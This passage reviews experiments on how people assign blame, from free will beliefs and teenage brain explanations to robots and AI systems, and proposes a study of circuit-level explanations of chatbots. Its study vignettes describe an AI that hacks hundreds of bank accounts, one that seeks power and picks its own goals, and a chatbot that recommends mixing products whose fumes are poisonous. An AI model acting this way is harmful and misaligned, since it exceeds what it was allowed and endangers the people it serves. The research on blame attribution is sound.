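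So ordinary people may be closer to Morse's view than Greene and Cohen supposed. *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will* also supports this. It tested people's reactions to a detailed description of a brain-imaging technology, much like the one in Greene and Cohen's imagined film of somebody choosing between soup and salad. The results contradicted the prediction that most people would think the technology impossible, or would think that it ruled out free will and responsibility if it existed.

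People who believe more firmly in free will tend to favour slightly harsher punishment. Walton, Kirkland and Bastian (2026), in *Free will belief predicts everyday punitiveness across 44 countries*, asked 8,917 people how much punishment somebody deserved for small wrongs, such as keeping the extra change after a parking attendant's mistake. Within a country, people whose belief was one standard deviation stronger rated the deserved punishment about a tenth of a point higher on a seven-point scale. The survey can't show whether the belief or the punitiveness comes first, and some people may believe in free will partly because they want to punish.

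Blakey's own experiment involved a more specific explanation. He surveyed 728 people at the National Theatre in London, either before or after they watched *Brainstorm*, a play about teenage brain development. The play explains that the parts of the brain that make risks exciting mature sooner than those that restrain impulses. People surveyed afterwards considered a teenager who committed an assault less responsible than people surveyed beforehand did, but the play did not change views of an adult who did the same. Those who had seen the play also thought the teenager was less likely than the adult to offend again.

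That is roughly how a careful audience should respond. Adults have brains too, but the play gave no reason to think they lack self-control. The audience seems to have noticed what the explanation implied about teenagers' capacities, not just that it mentioned the brain.

### Robots with and without minds

Experiments suggest that people's judgements of a robot's responsibility depend heavily on whether a description of its action mentions a state of mind. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (O'Reilly, Marchesi and Wykowska, 2025) reports seven experiments with stories in which a robot's or a human's action had good or bad consequences. When the stories described the agent's state of mind, people held both the robot and the human more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones. They also judged the human's action more intentional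 when the consequences were bad, but not the robot's.

The researchers then removed the descriptions of mental states and clarified the question about responsibility, and the pattern reversed. People gave both robots and humans more praise for good consequences than blame for bad ones, and judged the good ones more intentional. O'Reilly and colleagues suggest that people assume the best about an agent when nothing in the story points to a guilty mind.

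The study changed two things, so the wording of the stories may not account for the whole reversal in responsibility. But the result suggests that the wording of a report on a chatbot's behaviour could affect how much blame readers assign. "The model wanted to embarrass a beginner" and "a feature for mockery raised the probability of these tokens" could both accurately describe the same answer. If the second attracts less blame, that may be because it leaves out a motive, not because the researchers found anything that excuses the behaviour.

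In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, Kneer and Stuart kept a robot's action the same and varied what it could understand. Their 347 American participants read about Jarvis, a robot that manages potato fields and uses a new fertiliser although it is aware of a 20% chance of polluting the groundwater. One version of Jarvis has concepts such as "potato" and "dollar" but not "pollution" or "human health". A second also has the concepts of pollution and human health, and can form and test hypotheses about what people are thinking. A third also has something like emotions, such as distress, which it has learned to associate with a low battery.

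People blamed the simplest robot much less than the other two, and were much less inclined to say that it knew it was putting people at risk. The quasi-emotions made no difference. These participants did not seem to require feelings before they blamed a machine, although Véliz thinks a machine without feelings can't be morally responsible. They also rated the act about equally wrong in all three versions, so they could think it was wrong without thinking it was the robot's fault.

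Participants in this experiment received something fairly close to a mechanistic explanation, because they learned which concepts the robot used. The result suggests that learning how a system works internally can lead people to blame it more. If jurors heard that the chatbot had represented the fumes as poisonous before it recommended mixing the products, they might blame it more than if they had seen only its answer.

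Kneer and Stuart also conclude that people shift blame from a robot's owner to the robot as the robot becomes more sophisticated. Their evidence for this is weak, because the difference in blame for the farming company just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055). However, participants thought the company had acted more wrongly when it relied on the simplest robot.

In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), Stuart and Kneer compared Jarvis the robot with a human employee and a subcontracting company. The 513 participants' judgements of whether using the fertiliser was wrong depended mainly on whether the agent knew about the pollution, and hardly at all on whether it was a robot, a human or a company. They still blamed the robot less than the human or the company for the same decision. Few seemed to think that the robot "knew" only in a figurative sense, since most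 declined to say so when given the chance.

### A bank robbery by an AI

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments that come closer to present AI systems. British and American participants read that a widely used AI had hacked hundreds of bank accounts after a conversation with a user called Henry Brown. They rated each party's blame from 0 to 100, and the ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total.

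About 160 people took part in the experiment on autonomy, each assigned to one of three versions, with more than 50 people per version. In the low-autonomy version, Henry tells the AI to hack the bank. In the medium version, he asks it only to make money quickly, and the AI itself decides to hack. In the high version, he mentions that he needs money for a political campaign, and the AI, which has begun to seek power, chooses both the goal and the method.

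A later experiment with about 160 new participants added the AI's developer to the scenario. In the low-autonomy version, the developer's tests had found that the AI could attack banks, and the developer released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the medium-autonomy version, the developer had not tested the AI enough.

| Version of the story | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user | Blame for the developer |
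|---|---|---|---|
| Low autonomy | 47 | 87 | Not in the story |
| Medium autonomy | 74 | 50 | Not in the story |
| High autonomy | 73 | 49 | Not in the story |
| Low autonomy, developer ignored its tests | 49 | 88 | 78 |
| Medium autonomy, developer tested too little | 68 | 36 | 82 |

People mostly blamed whoever had thought of the hacking. Letting the AI choose its own goal as well as its method made no further difference. Carro and Lagnado suggest that when the AI merely carries out an order, people see it as passing on the user's influence and focus their blame on the user.

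Adding the developer to the medium version reduced the blame people gave the user, Henry, from 50 to 36. The AI's blame also fell, from 74 to 68, but only Henry's fall was statistically significant. Carro and Lagnado conclude that bringing in another human changes how people judge the other humans but not the AI. That may be right, but they did not find a significant difference between the two falls, and they compared separate groups who read slightly different stories. In the story with the developer, Henry also goes shopping and leaves the AI unsupervised. That ought to have increased his blame, so the developer's effect on him may be larger than 14 points.

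People blamed the developer about as much for testing too little as for ignoring a test result. This fits the view that a company should not gain by failing to look for faults, although the two stories also differed in how guilty the user was. In the medium version, participants blamed the developer more than the AI, even though the AI had chosen to rob the bank. These participants readily found somebody to blame, although Matthias and Sparrow feared that autonomous machines would leave nobody to blame.

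Carro and Lagnado also tested the reversed roles with 160 participants. When a man decided on his own to hack the bank after an AI told him to make money quickly, he received 94 points of blame, compared with 74 for an AI that made the same decision. When the AI explicitly ordered the hacking and he carried it out, he received 87 and the AI 57. So people blame AI systems, but they seem to hold humans to a higher standard.

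The last experiment, again with 160 people, divided the AI into a language model that works out the steps and a separate tool that carries them out. In the medium version, participants gave the language model 70 points of blame and the tool 79, similar to the 74 for the whole AI. But the user's blame fell from 50 to 28, even though his conduct was the same and the extra detail gave no good reason to excuse him. Perhaps he seemed less important when the list of contributors was longer.

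A company could take advantage of this by describing its chatbot's components in detail. Even an accurate description might draw attention away from the people who released the chatbot. The experiment doesn't show that this would work, because the story with two components did not mention a developer.

### Explaining one's own wrongdoing

People are also selective about when they want a scientific explanation. In *Self-serving beliefs about science*, Cruz and Mata (2024) asked 124 Portuguese psychology students to describe a good deed and a bad one, done either by themselves or by an acquaintance, and to rate from 1 to 9 how well science could explain each. Students rated their own bad deeds 7.1 and their own good deeds 6.3, but rated acquaintances' bad and good deeds almost the same, at 6.5 and 6.4.

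In two further experiments, with 89 and 91 British and American participants, people recalled something immoral they had done and imagined that scientists either could or could not explain it. Those who imagined an explanation expected to feel less guilty, by more than a point on a nine-point scale in both experiments. They were also more inclined to attribute the act to circumstances. Imagining that an explanation existed was enough to produce these effects, even though participants did not learn what it was and so could not have got a real excuse from it.

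Cullen, in *When do circumstances excuse?*, found that people's moral attitudes often predict which explanations of an act they prefer far better than their beliefs about what the act depended on. An outsider who already dislikes an AI company may therefore prefer to explain its model's behaviour by the company's greed, while an admirer may prefer to explain it by an unforeseeable interaction between two training rewards.

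Cruz and Mata tested individuals, not developers or companies. A developer that explains a chatbot's answer is also describing the chatbot's behaviour, not directly its own. But the people who write such explanations may have chosen the training data or approved the release, and they could find a technical account comforting for the same reason. One sign would be a company that explained its model's failures by features and circuits but its successes by its staff's talent. Readers can guard against this by asking for an account of the staff's decisions too.

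### Testing a circuit-level explanation

None of these experiments gave people a circuit-level explanation of a language model. Carro and Lagnado came closest by dividing an AI into a language model and a tool, but naming these parts doesn't explain how they produced the AI's behaviour. Predictions about how jurors would react to the joke feature therefore have to combine results about tumours, potato-farming robots and bank robberies, which are not all consistent.

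Researchers could test this directly by telling four groups about the woman and the bucket and giving each group a different account of the chatbot's answer. The first group would get no explanation. The second would learn that researchers had found the circuit that produced the answer, and would see a diagram of it, but wouldn't be told what its parts represent. The third would learn that the circuit had reacted to a brand name and never represented the danger. The fourth would learn that it had represented both the danger and an aim of hurting beginners. Each participant would rate how much they blame the chatbot, the engineers and the company.

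The uninformative diagram should make no difference to how much people blame the chatbot, because everyone already knows that something inside it produced the answer. If blame fell anyway, that would be good evidence of the mistake Morse describes. People who blame chatbots at all should blame the third one less than the fourth. The researchers would have to use words like "wanted" and "knew" equally often in both accounts to make the comparison fair. Otherwise, they might only be repeating O'Reilly and colleagues' experiment.

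The company's blame rating should depend on other facts, such as whether a routine check would have found the circuit before release. Half of each group could read that a routine check would have found it, and the other half that no method available at the time could have. If the diagram reduced the company's blame as much in the first half as in the second, jurors would need a warning about such diagrams before seeing one in court.
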